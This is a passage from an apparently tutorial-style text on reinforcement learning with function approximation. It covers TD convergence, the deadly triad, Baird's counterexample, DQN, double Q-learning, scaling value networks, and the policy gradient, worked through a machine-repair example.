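| Value error | 39.79 | 79.58 | 39.79 | 10.30 |
| Projected Bellman error | 31.67 | 63.33 | 31.67 | 18.36 |
| Bellman error | 16.89 | 33.77 | 16.89 | 44.07 |

On-policy TD learning converges to the TD fixed point, shown in the second row. The average targets there are 61.30 for Good and 52.00 for Worn, which no value of w can match. The closest values it can produce are the current ones, 63.33 and 31.67, so on average w does not change.

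Values with large errors can still lead to good decisions. In all three rows, V(Good) exceeds V(Worn) by more than 10, which is enough to make a repair worthwhile, so an operator who knows the model would still repair a Worn machine. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that the value function with the smallest value error is not necessarily the best one for finding a good policy, but they know of no clearly better objective.

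### Why on-policy learning is stable

With a linear formula, the average TD update is α(b − Aθ), where

b = E[Rφ(S)] and A = E[φ(S)(φ(S) − γφ(S′))ᵀ]

For the machine, this is α(15.83 − 0.5w), which pulls w towards 31.67 from either side. In general, sufficiently small average updates shrink any error in the weights if vᵀAv is positive for every nonzero vector v. Let f(s) be the change in the estimate for state s when the weights change by v. Then

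vᵀAv = E[f(S)²] − γE[f(S)f(S′)]

If the agent has followed its policy for a long time, the next state S′ has the same distribution as the present state S, so f(S) and f(S′) have the same mean square. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of their product cannot exceed that mean square, so vᵀAv is at least (1−γ)E[f(S)²], which is positive unless some features are redundant. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) uses this argument, which comes from John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy.

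In 1997, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that on-policy linear TD learning converges with probability 1 under standard conditions on the step sizes and the environment. They also showed that the error of the values it converges to is at most 1/(1−γ) times the lowest achievable error, or 10 times at γ = 0.9.

For the one-step method, the geometry gives a tighter bound. Applying Tπ and then Π multiplies distances by at most γ. It leaves the TD fixed point where it is and moves Vπ to ΠVπ, the best point on the plane. The distance from the TD fixed point to ΠVπ is therefore at most γ times the distance from the TD fixed point to Vπ. The line from Vπ to ΠVπ meets the plane at a right angle, so by Pythagoras the value error at the TD fixed point is at most the lowest value error plus γ² times this same error. Solving for this error shows that it is at most 1/(1−γ²) times the lowest value error, or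 5.3 times at γ = 0.9. For the machine, the actual factor is 3.2.

*Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) shows that temporal-difference (TD) learning can converge without the Markov property. If an agent uses a few recent observations as its state, its value estimates still converge when the process has stable long-run averages and past events lose their influence quickly enough. The limit is the TD fixed point of an artificial MDP built from those averages. Its error comes partly from the projection and partly from the older observations that the state leaves out.

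Sarsa is also on-policy, but its policy changes as the weights change. Melo and colleagues prove that linear Sarsa converges on finite problems if every action keeps a minimum probability and the action probabilities change slowly enough with the weights. An ε-greedy policy violates the second condition, because its probabilities jump when a different action gets the highest estimate. A policy that becomes greedy in the limit violates both, so their proof does not cover the exploration schedule under which tabular Sarsa converges to Q*.

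### How the weights can grow without limit

Sutton and Barto explain the danger with two states whose estimates are w and 2w. The first always leads to the second, and every reward is zero, so w = 0 gives the correct values. Suppose w = 10, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The first state has an estimate of 10 and a target of 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the update raises w to 10.8. But this also raises the second state's estimate to 21.6, and the TD error grows from 8 to 8.64. If the program updates only the first state, the rule is

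w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w

so w grows by 8% with each update and about 2,200-fold in 100 updates. A smaller step size only slows this down, because the weight diverges for any positive step size whenever γ is above 0.5.

An on-policy agent could not keep updating only the first state. Each visit would lead it to the second state, where it would soon correct the high estimate because no reward follows. Off-policy training can leave out that correction if the behavior policy leaves the second state through actions the target policy would never take.

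The machine with the working-parts feature has the same pair of estimates, because a repair takes it from a state valued at w to one valued at 2w. On-policy learning updates Good five times for each update of Worn, which keeps w bounded. Suppose instead that the records come from an operator who always ran a Good machine but repaired a Worn one only one time in five, and that the machine spent half its time in each state. Importance sampling weights each repair by five and each run of a Worn machine by zero, which corrects for the actions but not for how often each state appears. The average update to w is then α(7.5 + 0.02w). Starting from w = 0 with α = 0.1, updates of this average size push the estimate for a Good machine past 100, the highest possible return, after 63 steps. After 1,000 steps the estimate is about 4,800 and still growing.

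A counterexample Leemon Baird published in 1995 shows that having enough weights does not prevent divergence. Sutton and Barto's version has seven states and eight weights, every reward is zero, and the formula can represent any value function exactly. Six states have estimates 2wᵢ + w₈, and the seventh has w₇ + 2w₈. The target policy always moves to the seventh state, but the training data cover all seven equally. When the seventh state has the highest estimate, updates to the other six raise w₈, which raises their shared target twice as fast. The weights diverge for any positive step size, even if the updates use exact averages from a known model instead of random samples. They converge if the states are updated with on-policy frequencies.

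The estimates can diverge even if the weights are fitted fully to the targets in each round instead of being adjusted by small gradient steps. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed this by letting the second state in the w and 2w pair return to itself with probability 1−ε and end the episode otherwise. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the Bellman operator turns the estimates w and 2w into targets of 1.8w and 1.71w, so the largest entry falls from 2w to 1.8w. But the least-squares fit to these targets is 1.044w and 2.088w, so both estimates grow by 4.4% a round. The Bellman operator shrinks the largest error, but the fit can enlarge it again. This doesn't happen with an exact table, which needs no fit.

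### Removing one part of the triad

Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. Learning can become unstable when all three are present, and removing any one can prevent this. The table shows this for the pair of states valued at w and 2w, still with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1.

| Part removed | Change to the method | Effect in the example | Price |
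|---|---|---|---|
| Function approximation | Store the two values separately | The first estimate settles at 0.9 times the second, which no longer moves | A table is impossible in large state spaces |
| Bootstrapping | Use the whole return, which is zero | w shrinks by 10% with each update | Returns are noisy, and the agent must wait for them |
| Off-policy learning | Also update the second state, which leads back to the first | w shrinks by 16% per round trip | The agent cannot learn about one policy from another's data |

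Long n-step returns reduce bootstrapping without removing it. Sarsa can often replace Q-learning if the agent needs only one policy. But an agent might also learn to predict the results of many ways of acting, such as how long the walk home would take or whether a basketball shot would go in. Its single stream of experience cannot match all those policies at once, so this learning has to be off-policy.

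A less drastic remedy is to use only approximators that average their targets. Nearest-neighbour methods and state aggregation never extrapolate beyond the range of their targets, so fitting them cannot increase the largest error. But averaging can hide useful differences between states. If Good and Worn share one group, on-policy learning converges to a value of 75 for both. An operator who relies on these values never repairs the machine, because a Good machine seems to be worth no more than a Worn one.

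### Changing the update instead

Some methods keep all three parts but change the update. The residual-gradient method restores the missing term, so it performs gradient descent on the Bellman error itself. In the w and 2w example, each update multiplies w by 0.936, so w converges to zero.

Its solutions can be poor, as the last row of the earlier error table shows, and it is hard to learn from ordinary data. The gradient multiplies two averages over the next state, so an unbiased estimate needs two independent next states from the same starting state. A simulator can provide both, but the operator of a real machine sees only one. With a single sample, the method minimises the average squared TD error, which also penalises differences between the possible next values. For the machine, this distorts the values even with a full table and unlimited data, giving 76.36 for Good and 68.20 for Worn.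 The difference is only 8.16, so an operator who relied on these values would wrongly stop repairing the machine.

No method can find the minimum of the Bellman error from features, actions and rewards alone. Sutton and Barto prove this with two processes that produce the same data. In the first, state B is equally likely to return to itself with a reward of −1 or lead to A with a reward of 1. In the second, B is two states with identical features. One always gives a reward of 1 and leads to A, and the other always gives −1 and leads to either B state. Setting all weights to zero gives a Bellman error of 0 in the first process but ⅔ in the second, where other weights give a lower error. The agent cannot determine from the data which process it is in, and therefore which weights are best.

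Gradient-TD methods minimise the projected Bellman error, which the data do determine. With δ for the TD error, Sutton and Barto write it as

E[δφ]ᵀ E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[δφ]

The gradient is again a product of averages, but the agent can estimate some of them with a second set of weights, h, instead of a second sample. Leaving out the importance sampling weights, one version is

h ← h + β[δ − h·φ(s)]φ(s)

θ ← θ + α[φ(s) − γφ(s′)] (h·φ(s))

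The first line fits a prediction of the TD error from the features, and the second changes θ to reduce the predicted error. This roughly doubles the computation per step, which still grows linearly with the number of weights. Gradient-TD methods converge off-policy under standard conditions, including on Baird's counterexample.

Gradient-TD methods cannot make the TD fixed point a good solution. With the machine's off-policy records, the only w with zero projected Bellman error is −375, which values a Good machine at −750 and a Worn one at −375, although the machine's returns cannot fall below −50. Under the same weighting, the value error is lowest at w = 43.7, so the feature allows much better estimates. Gradient-TD still converges to −375, and an operator who relied on the result would never repair a Worn machine. The bound on the value error does not rule out such a result because it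 relies on on-policy weighting. Convergence is also very slow here. At α = 0.1, halving the distance to −375 takes about 43,000 updates even after h has settled.

Emphatic-TD methods keep the semi-gradient but change how much each update counts. They multiply it by an emphasis M, in addition to the usual importance sampling weight. With equal interest in all states, the emphasis follows

M ← 1 + γρM

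where ρ is the importance sampling weight of the previous action. States that the target policy would often reach thus receive more weight, and this makes the average update stable. On the same records, Good gets 80.5% of the total emphasis and Worn 19.5%, which is close to the on-policy split of 5 to 1. The solution is w = 33.2, not far from the on-policy 31.67.

The drawback is high variance. Every repair in the records has ρ = 5, so several repairs in quick succession can make M enormous. Its average stays finite, but its average square grows by about 20% a step without limit. A few updates can therefore be large enough to undo many earlier ones.

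### What is known about linear Q-learning

The methods so far evaluate a fixed policy. Q-learning adds a further problem because the greedy policy in its target changes with the weights. Variants of Baird's example make it diverge, and researchers long believed that linear Q-learning was generally unsafe. In 2018, Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which it had diverged while the agent followed an ε-greedy policy based on its own estimates, but they also knew of no theory that explained this.

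Melo and colleagues proved convergence for a fixed behavior policy under a condition on the features. In the corrected version of their paper, the condition is

E[(φ(S, A)·v)²] ≥ 2(1 + η)γ² E[(φ(S, a_θ)·v)²]

for some η > 0, every direction v and all weights θ. A is the action the agent takes and a_θ is the greedy one. Roughly, the data must carry enough information about every action that could become greedy. If the feature vectors have the same length for all actions, the condition requires γ < 1/√2, or about 0.71, so it already fails at γ = 0.9. Melo and colleagues say that it will seldom hold in practice.

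In 2024 Sean Meyn, one of the three, proved the much more general result that, with probability 1, the standard algorithm's weights eventually stay within a fixed bound. The agent must pick a random action with probability ε and otherwise use softmax choice with an adaptive temperature. Once the length of the weight vector exceeds 1, the temperature rises in proportion to it, so doubling all the weights leaves the action probabilities unchanged. The result also requires ε to be small enough and the softmax part to be close enough to greedy.

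The on-policy argument may explain why this works. When the weights are very large, the rewards barely affect the updates. Since the agent takes nearly greedy actions, the maximum in Q-learning's target is close to the value of the action it will take next. Learning is therefore almost on-policy, and on-policy updates shrink large weights. This reasoning does not apply to Baird's example, because the behavior policy there does not depend on the estimates.

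Liu and colleagues add a rate to Meyn's result. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, their bound on the expected squared length of the weight vector has two parts. The first is a multiple of the initial squared length and falls as a power of t, and the second is constant. Their result requires neither a target network (a slowly changing copy of the weights used to compute targets) nor an artificial limit on the weights.

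A bounded estimate can still be useless, because the bound can exceed any return the task allows, and the weights can keep moving within it forever or settle at different points in different runs. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise*, make the distinction between boundedness and convergence precise for a related class of algorithms. They compare the random updates with a smooth path that follows the average update. Under their conditions, the updates approach a bounded set that these paths never leave. The set is a single point if every path leads stably to that point. Otherwise, it can contain cycles or several resting points. Even convergence to one point would not guarantee Q*, because the features may be unable to represent it.

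Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give a test for convergence to a single point. The maximum in the target selects one action in each state, and for any fixed selection the average update is linear, so they treat learning as a system that switches between matrices, one for each possible selection. The joint spectral radius of these matrices is the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of them can produce. If it is below 1, the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and the average updates converge to it exponentially fast. Without such a condition, the equation can have several solutions or none.

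The test can reject cases that converge, because it allows for every switching sequence, including those that learning would never produce. It also involves one matrix for each deterministic policy, which makes it hard to apply to large problems.

Lee and Lim also show that Q-learning and repeated least-squares fitting can behave differently even when they have the same solution. Both of their examples have zero rewards and γ = 0.9. In the first, each round of fitting multiplies the weight by about −4, while the average Q-learning update reaches the correct answer in one step. The second has a single state with a feature of 10. Fitting multiplies the weight by 0.9 per round, but Q-learning with a step size of 0.5 multiplies it by −4. Q-learning converges in this example with any positive step size below 0.2, whereas no positive step size prevents divergence in the w and 2w example.

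Wang (2026), in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, builds stability into the approximation. The method extends averaging to infinitely many weights. One operation reconstructs action values from the weights, and another compresses Bellman targets back into weights by taking weighted averages. Neither operation can increase the largest difference between two functions. A round of reconstruction, Bellman update and compression therefore shrinks that difference to at most γ times its previous size, as value iteration does with a table.

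This guarantees a single solution, which Wang's algorithms approach from one continuous run of experience, even if another policy chose the actions. After n steps, the main error term shrinks like 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The amount of data needed depends on the number of meaningfully different features rather than the number of weights. If compressing and reconstructing Q* changes no value by more than e, the solution is within e/(1−γ) of Q*, or 10e at γ = 0.9. Wang applies the method to the last layer of a neural network whose earlier layers stay frozen. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning trains those layers too, so the features change during learning and the guarantee no longer applies.

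## Deep Q-networks

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the action values in Q-learning and learns all its features from the agent's experience. It has all three parts of the deadly triad, and the convergence results for linear formulas don't cover it. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues nonetheless trained one to play seven Atari games from the screen image. It outscored all earlier learning methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. In 2015, Mnih and a larger team published results for a bigger network on 49 games.

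Earlier work had given little reason to expect deep Q-networks to succeed. Two decades before, the backgammon program TD-Gammon had reached a superhuman level using a network with a single hidden layer, but the same method did worse at chess, Go and checkers. Mnih and colleagues recount that many researchers concluded backgammon was a special case, partly because its dice may make the values smoother. After examples of divergence appeared, most researchers turned to linear function approximation.

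### From the screen to action values

The input, an 84 × 84 × 4 block of numbers made by stacking the last four frames, goes first to convolutional layers. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. In the 2015 version, the first layer has 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time, so each produces a 20 × 20 map. Two more convolutional layers turn these into 64 maps of 7 × 7. A layer of 512 units then combines them, and the last layer has one output for each action. Every layer except the last replaces negative results with zero.

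Convolution greatly reduces the number of weights needed to process the large input. The first layer has about 8,200 weights, whereas using a separate weight for every connection between the input numbers and the numbers in its 32 feature maps would take 361 million. A filter also uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to detect a ball in one corner, it can detect one in the others too.

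DQN has a separate output for each action, so one forward pass gives all the values needed to compute the maximum in Q-learning. A network that took the action as part of its input and returned a single value would have to run once for each action, up to 18 times in Atari games.

For a stored step with state S, action A, reward R and next state S′, the loss is the squared TD error:

L(θ) = [R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a; θ⁻) − Q(S, A; θ)]²

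Here θ denotes the network's current weights, and θ⁻ denotes the weights used to compute the target. If the step ended the game, the target is R. Training treats the target as a constant, so this is again the semi-gradient update. The loss contains only the output for the action the agent took, but the update also changes the other outputs because they share the earlier layers.

Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each game because one set of weights would not suit them all, but they kept the design and settings the same. Since game scores differ widely in scale, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. This limits the size of the errors and lets one step size work across games, but it also removes the difference between a reward of 10 and a reward of 1,000.

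### Replay memory

An agent that learned from each step as it happened would train on long runs of nearly identical screens, but stochastic gradient descent works better with varied examples. Its training data would also depend heavily on its latest weights. If the network currently gives moving left the highest value, most new examples come from the left side of the screen, and if moving right later gets the highest value, most come from the right. Mnih and colleagues warn that this feedback can trap the weights in a poor solution or even make them diverge.

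DQN stores its steps in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, which mix different situations and the behavior of many past policies. The 2015 version keeps the last million steps, about 18.5 hours of play, and updates the weights after every fourth step using 32 stored steps. Each step therefore contributes to eight updates on average, so DQN needs less experience to learn. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely without replay.

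A drawback of experience replay is that it requires off-policy learning, because older versions of the agent produced much of the data. Mnih and colleagues chose Q-learning for this reason. Another drawback is that it samples transitions uniformly, so one in which the agent loses a life gets no more weight than an uneventful one.

### Target network

Consecutive screens look alike, so raising the estimated value of one usually raises that of the next. The target then rises along with the estimate that is supposed to approach it. The 2013 algorithm did not prevent this because it computed its targets with the current weights. The 2015 version uses a target network, a copy of the weights that it updates only every 10,000 steps. Between these updates, the network fits fixed targets, as in supervised learning.

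Computing targets from a frozen copy of the weights delays the feedback from updates to targets but does not remove it. In the pair of states valued at w and 2w, with γ = 0.9, zero rewards and updates to the first state only, a frozen copy w⁻ gives a target of 1.8w⁻. If w reaches this target before the next copy, each copy multiplies w⁻ by 1.8, so w still diverges.

### Scores on Atari games

The 2015 network trained on each game for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play. Researchers usually report scores on a scale where random play gets 0% and a professional human tester gets 100%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) reports a median of 93.5% for DQN over the 49 games. The mean is 241% because some scores are very high, such as 1,327% on Breakout. DQN scored 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, where random play earns no points.

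These games are deterministic, so an agent can do well partly by remembering sequences of moves. DQN's median score fell to 47.5% when tests started from positions in a human expert's games and lasted up to 30 minutes instead of five. The longer games also affect the scores, so the drop does not measure memorisation alone.

DQN's scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 scored above the human benchmark on all 57 games in the set that had become standard.

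### Why the largest estimate is too high

Q-learning's target uses the largest of several estimates, and an estimate is more likely to be the largest if its error is positive. Suppose a state has ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every estimate is correct on average, but the largest of the ten averages 1.54. With two actions the average is 0.56, and with 18 it is 1.82.

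Bootstrapping passes the excess on to earlier states. If every state had ten such actions, no rewards, and fresh errors of this size in each round of updates, the average estimate m would settle where

m = γ(m + 1.54)

This gives 13.9 at γ = 0.9 and 152 at γ = 0.99, although every true value is 0.

Errors in the value estimates can cause overestimation even if they are not random. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if the errors in the estimated values of k equally good actions average zero and have a mean square of C, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(k−1)). For ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is about 0.33.

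They also demonstrate overestimation without noise. In each state, all ten actions have the same true value. They fit a separate polynomial for each action to exact values at a few sampled states. Between these states the polynomials differ from one another, and the highest lies above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials pass through every sample but are less accurate in between, so they overestimate even more. Greater capacity therefore does not prevent overestimation when data are limited.

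The excess can change the agent's choices because it is larger in states where the actions have similar values. An excess common to all values would cancel out, as it did in value iteration. In the machine example, suppose all four estimates of Q* have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 10. The larger estimate for a Good machine then averages 78.54, which is 1.42 too high. For a Worn machine, where the action gap is only 2.44, it averages 68.92, which is 4.51 too high. The difference between the two states shrinks from 12.71 to 9.63, and a repair is worthwhile only if this difference exceeds 10. The average targets for a Worn machine are therefore 66.02 for running and 65.69 for repairing, even though repairing is the better action.

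### Double Q-learning

In ordinary Q-learning, an error that makes the agent select an action also raises the value it assigns to that action. Hado van Hasselt introduced double Q-learning in 2010 to separate the two steps. The agent keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and uses each experience to update one of them, chosen at random. When it updates Q₁, the target is

R + γQ₂(S′, argmaxₐ Q₁(S′, a))

where argmax means the action with the highest estimate. Q₁ selects the action and Q₂ evaluates it. If the two tables have independent errors, an action that Q₁ overrates gets no extra value from Q₂. In the example with ten actions, the average falls from 1.54 to 0.

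When the actions differ in value, double Q-learning tends to underestimate the maximum value, because Q₁ sometimes selects a worse action. With the same errors as before, the machine's average values are 74.78 for Good and 63.36 for Worn, both too low. But they differ by 11.42, so repairing a Worn machine still has the higher target.

Double DQN applies this to neural networks. The current network selects the next action, and the target network evaluates it:

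R + γQ(S′, argmaxₐ Q(S′, a; θ); θ⁻)

This needs no additional network, but the two networks' errors are far from independent because one network is an older copy of the other. Immediately after each copy, the networks are identical and the method is the same as ordinary Q-learning. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore describes the correction as partial.

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured DQN's overestimation by comparing its value estimates with the discounted rewards its best policy actually earned. The estimates were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, they grew enormously, and the scores fell as this happened.

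With settings tuned for the original DQN, Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%. When games started from positions taken from human play, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%, and it reached 116.7% with settings tuned for Double DQN, including less frequent copying of the target network. The score on Road Runner rose from 233% to 617%, but the score on Centipede fell from 63% to 21%. On Pong, DQN already played optimally despite slightly overestimating its values.

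Double DQN was much more stable than DQN, so van Hasselt and colleagues attributed DQN's instability to overestimation rather than to the deadly triad. Their experiment could not fully separate these causes, because a target that is too high can make value estimates grow, and shared weights can then amplify that growth.

### How often value estimates diverge

Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) later varied each part of the triad separately in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. They tested 336 settings of DQN on 57 Atari games, running each setting three times per game, for about 57,000 runs. The settings combined four kinds of target, three return lengths, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling the replay memory. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual training.

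With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, true values lie between −100 and 100. The experimenters counted any estimate outside this range as soft divergence, even if it later returned to it. The next table shows how the four kinds of target differ.

| Method | Selects the next action | Evaluates it | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | current network | current network | 61% |
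| Inverse double Q-learning | target network | current network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | target network | target network | one of the two lowest rates |
| Double Q-learning | current network | target network | about 10% |

Inverse double Q-learning separates the benefit of reducing overestimation from that of using a target network. It selects the action with the target network but takes the action's value from the network being trained. This change alone cut the rate from 61% to 33%. The rates were lowest when the values came from the target network, so both overestimation and immediate feedback contribute to the problem.

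No run diverged without bound, meaning that no calculation overflowed and produced invalid numbers. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100, which is very different from the steady growth in the linear examples. These results do not rule out unbounded growth in longer runs or with other networks.

Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced the pattern by adding a second weight u to the pair of states valued at w and 2w, which changed the estimates to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). When they updated both states equally often, the original estimates diverged. With the second weight, the estimates also grew at first but then converged to the correct value of zero. The example shows that a more flexible formula can recover from early growth, but it does not show that every large network will do so.

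Soft divergence occurred in 94% of Q-learning runs with one-step returns and 21% with ten-step returns. One possible reason is that overestimation accumulates less with longer returns. In the earlier calculation, the average estimate settles at about 15 instead of 152 when γ¹⁰ replaces γ. The ten-step returns also improved the scores, even though they were not corrected for the fact that older policies had chosen the actions.

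Under plain Q-learning, soft divergence rose from 53% with small networks to 67% with larger ones. The experimenters had expected the reverse, because they thought a larger network would behave more like a table and so be more stable. Under double Q-learning, soft divergence stayed at about 10% for all network sizes.

Stronger prioritisation made learning less stable. Prioritised replay selects a stored step with probability proportional to |TD error|ᵅ, where α is the strength of prioritisation, not the step size. Sampling is uniform at α = 0, and the experiment tested values up to α = 2. Raising α moves the training data further from what the agent would meet by following its policy. Soft divergence rose from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Importance sampling corrections reduced the problem somewhat.

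Settings with unrealistic value estimates usually had low scores, but not always. Some Q-learning runs played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, presumably because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. The best setting overall used plain Q-learning with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. Larger networks also gave the best scores, although soft divergence was more common with them under plain Q-learning.

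### Making larger networks work

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* that simply enlarging a network often makes value-based learning diverge. They list normalisation and classification losses among the techniques that have since made larger networks usable.

Jesse Farebrother and colleagues argued in 2024 for training value functions by classification. The network divides the range of possible values into bins and outputs a probability for each. Its value estimate is the average of the bin centers, weighted by these probabilities. A target of 64.4 becomes a narrow distribution over the bins around 64, and training adjusts the network's probabilities to match this distribution by minimizing cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Farebrother and colleagues reported better performance and scaling on tasks that included Atari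 games, robotic manipulation and chess.

Classification limits the damage from a bad target. With a squared error, the gradient at the output grows in proportion to the error, so one extreme target can greatly change the shared weights. With cross-entropy, the gradient at each bin's output cannot exceed 1. The estimate also stays within the range of the bins, although it can still be wrong.

In 2025, Matteo Gallici and colleagues published a version of deep Q-learning without a target network or replay memory. They used layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers within a layer to a common mean and spread. This stops the features from growing without limit, and so limits how much an update in one state can change the value of another. They ran many copies of the environment in parallel to get the varied data that a replay memory would otherwise provide. Their method was competitive with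 more elaborate agents on Atari games, so target networks and replay memory are useful for stabilising deep Q-learning but not necessary.

Other recent work asks how much experience and computation an agent needs. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, kept the network size fixed and varied σ, the number of updates per step of experience. The amount of experience D needed to reach a given score followed the formula

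D ≈ D_min + (b/σ)ᶜ

where D_min, b and c are constants fitted to each task. More updates can therefore replace some experience, but only down to a minimum. They found that the batch size, the number of stored steps in each update, should shrink as σ grows.

Fu and colleagues extended this to network size, using simulated robots. They measured the TD error on the training data and on separate validation data. On a humanoid crawling task, larger batches reduced the training error for every network size, but for layers 256 or 512 units wide, the validation error stopped falling or rose. Wider networks could use larger batches without this problem, up to a point.

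Fu and colleagues call the problem TD-overfitting. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely, often gets worse with a larger model, but here larger networks had lower errors on both sets of data. The researchers suggest that a small network has to use the same features for many different situations, so fitting the targets for some of them disturbs the values of others, which then produce poor targets in later updates. Small batches make the updates noisier, which keeps the network from following the poor targets too closely.

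To test this explanation, they trained a second network to match the main network's targets without influencing them. When the main network had a width of 512, even a second network of width 2,048 had a high validation error. When the main network had a width of 2,048, second networks of width 512 or 1,024 matched its targets quite well. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the capacity of the network fitting them.

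Increasing network size and the number of updates together worked best. With the same amount of computation, increasing only the number of updates took 26% more experience on average than increasing both, and increasing only the network size took 11% more. Predictions for combinations beyond the tested range were off by 18% on average.

These results seem to contradict the 2018 finding that larger networks are less stable, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

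| | 2018 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Atari games from screen images | Simulated robots |
| Choice of next action in the target | Highest of up to 18 estimates | Action from a separate policy network |
| Value network | Two convolutional layers and one hidden layer | Regularised residual network, in which layers add corrections to their input |
| Width of hidden layers | 64 to 512 | 256 to 4,096 |
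| Target network | In some settings | Always |
| Main measure | Estimates outside ±100 | TD error on validation data |

The widest hidden layer in the 2018 experiments had 512 units, which Fu and colleagues count as small, although widths are hard to compare across the different designs. The clear rise in soft divergence with network size also occurred under plain Q-learning, which uses no target network.

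The measures also detect different errors. A TD error can be small even when the estimate and its target are both far too high. Soft divergence detects impossible values but misses errors within the possible range. Both experiments show that larger networks can perform better. Neither experiment tested its networks under the other's conditions, so the results do not show how much of the improved stability comes from the network design, the target network or the greater width.

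### Loss of plasticity

A network can also fail by becoming less able to learn, even if its estimates stay plausible. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Rybkin and colleagues name changing targets as a cause, since a value network must keep fitting new ones as its policy and estimates change. They also note that simply making more updates per step of experience can reduce performance.

A network can lose capacity to fit new targets when many of its rectified linear units, which replace negative results with zero, become inactive. If an update makes a unit's result negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero and its own weights receive no gradient. It can then recover only if earlier layers change its inputs.

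If the machine began to wear out with probability 0.7 instead of 0.2, such a network might keep its old values despite plenty of new experience. A common remedy is to periodically reset some layers to random weights and retrain them from the replay memory. A table with a constant step size does not have this problem, because each entry responds to a new target as readily after a million updates as after the first.

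## Policy networks and critics

The machine's operator needs to know that a Worn machine should be repaired, but not the value of the Worn state. An agent can learn such a rule directly by training a policy network, whose weights θ determine the action probabilities π_θ(a | s). Training adjusts θ to raise the expected return.

### Why learn the policy itself

Q-learning has to find the action with the highest estimated value at every step. For a robot arm with seven motors and ten settings per motor, that means comparing ten million actions. If the settings are continuous, finding the best combination is a separate optimisation problem. A policy network can instead output the mean and spread of a bell curve for each motor, and the agent draws its settings from these curves.

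A policy network can also learn how random to be, which matters when the agent cannot observe the state. Suppose the machine's gauge is broken and the operator remembers no earlier steps. Always running the machine earns 4 a step in the long run, and always repairing it loses 5. An operator who repairs it with probability 1/8 at each step earns 5.06 a step, more than either deterministic rule.

The action probabilities from a policy network also vary smoothly with its weights, so training can improve the policy by following a gradient. A greedy agent instead switches abruptly from one action to another when their value estimates cross.

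### The policy gradient

Let J(θ) be the expected return from the start of an episode. Changing θ changes which states the agent reaches as well as what it does in them, so the gradient of J seems to require the unknown transition probabilities. However, the probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so the transition terms disappear from the derivative. Rewards that came before an action also drop out, since the action cannot affect them. The result is the policy gradient theorem:

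∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Qπ(Sₜ, Aₜ) ∇log π_θ(Aₜ | Sₜ)]

The vector ∇log π_θ(a | s) is the direction in which the weights must move to make action a more likely in state s. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, replaces the unknown Qπ with the observed return:

θ ← θ + αγᵗGₜ ∇log π_θ(Aₜ | Sₜ)

Suppose the operator always runs a Good machine and repairs a Worn one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 this is the coin-toss policy, under which a Worn machine is worth 59.73. Repairing it is worth 61.70 and running it 57.75. The derivative of the log probability is 0.5 for a repair and −0.5 for a run, so (leaving out α and γᵗ) a repair changes θ by 30.85 on average and a run changes it by −28.88. The average of the two is 0.99, so θ slowly rises and repairs become more likely. But each update mostly reinforces whichever action the operator took, because all the returns are large and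 positive.

### Baselines and the advantage

Subtracting a baseline b(s) from the return removes most of this noise. It does not change the average update, because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1:

Σₐ π_θ(a | s) b(s) ∇log π_θ(a | s) = b(s) ∇Σₐ π_θ(a | s) = 0

This holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action. The usual choice is the state value, which gives the following updates for a Worn machine.

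| Baseline | Average update after a repair | Average update after a run | Overall average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30.85 | −28.88 | 0.99 | 30.2 |
| 59.73 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.5 |

With the baseline, running the machine also raises the probability of a repair, because running turned out worse than average. The remaining noise comes from the returns. Reducing the standard error to the size of the gradient takes about 940 independent returns without a baseline and about 21 with one.

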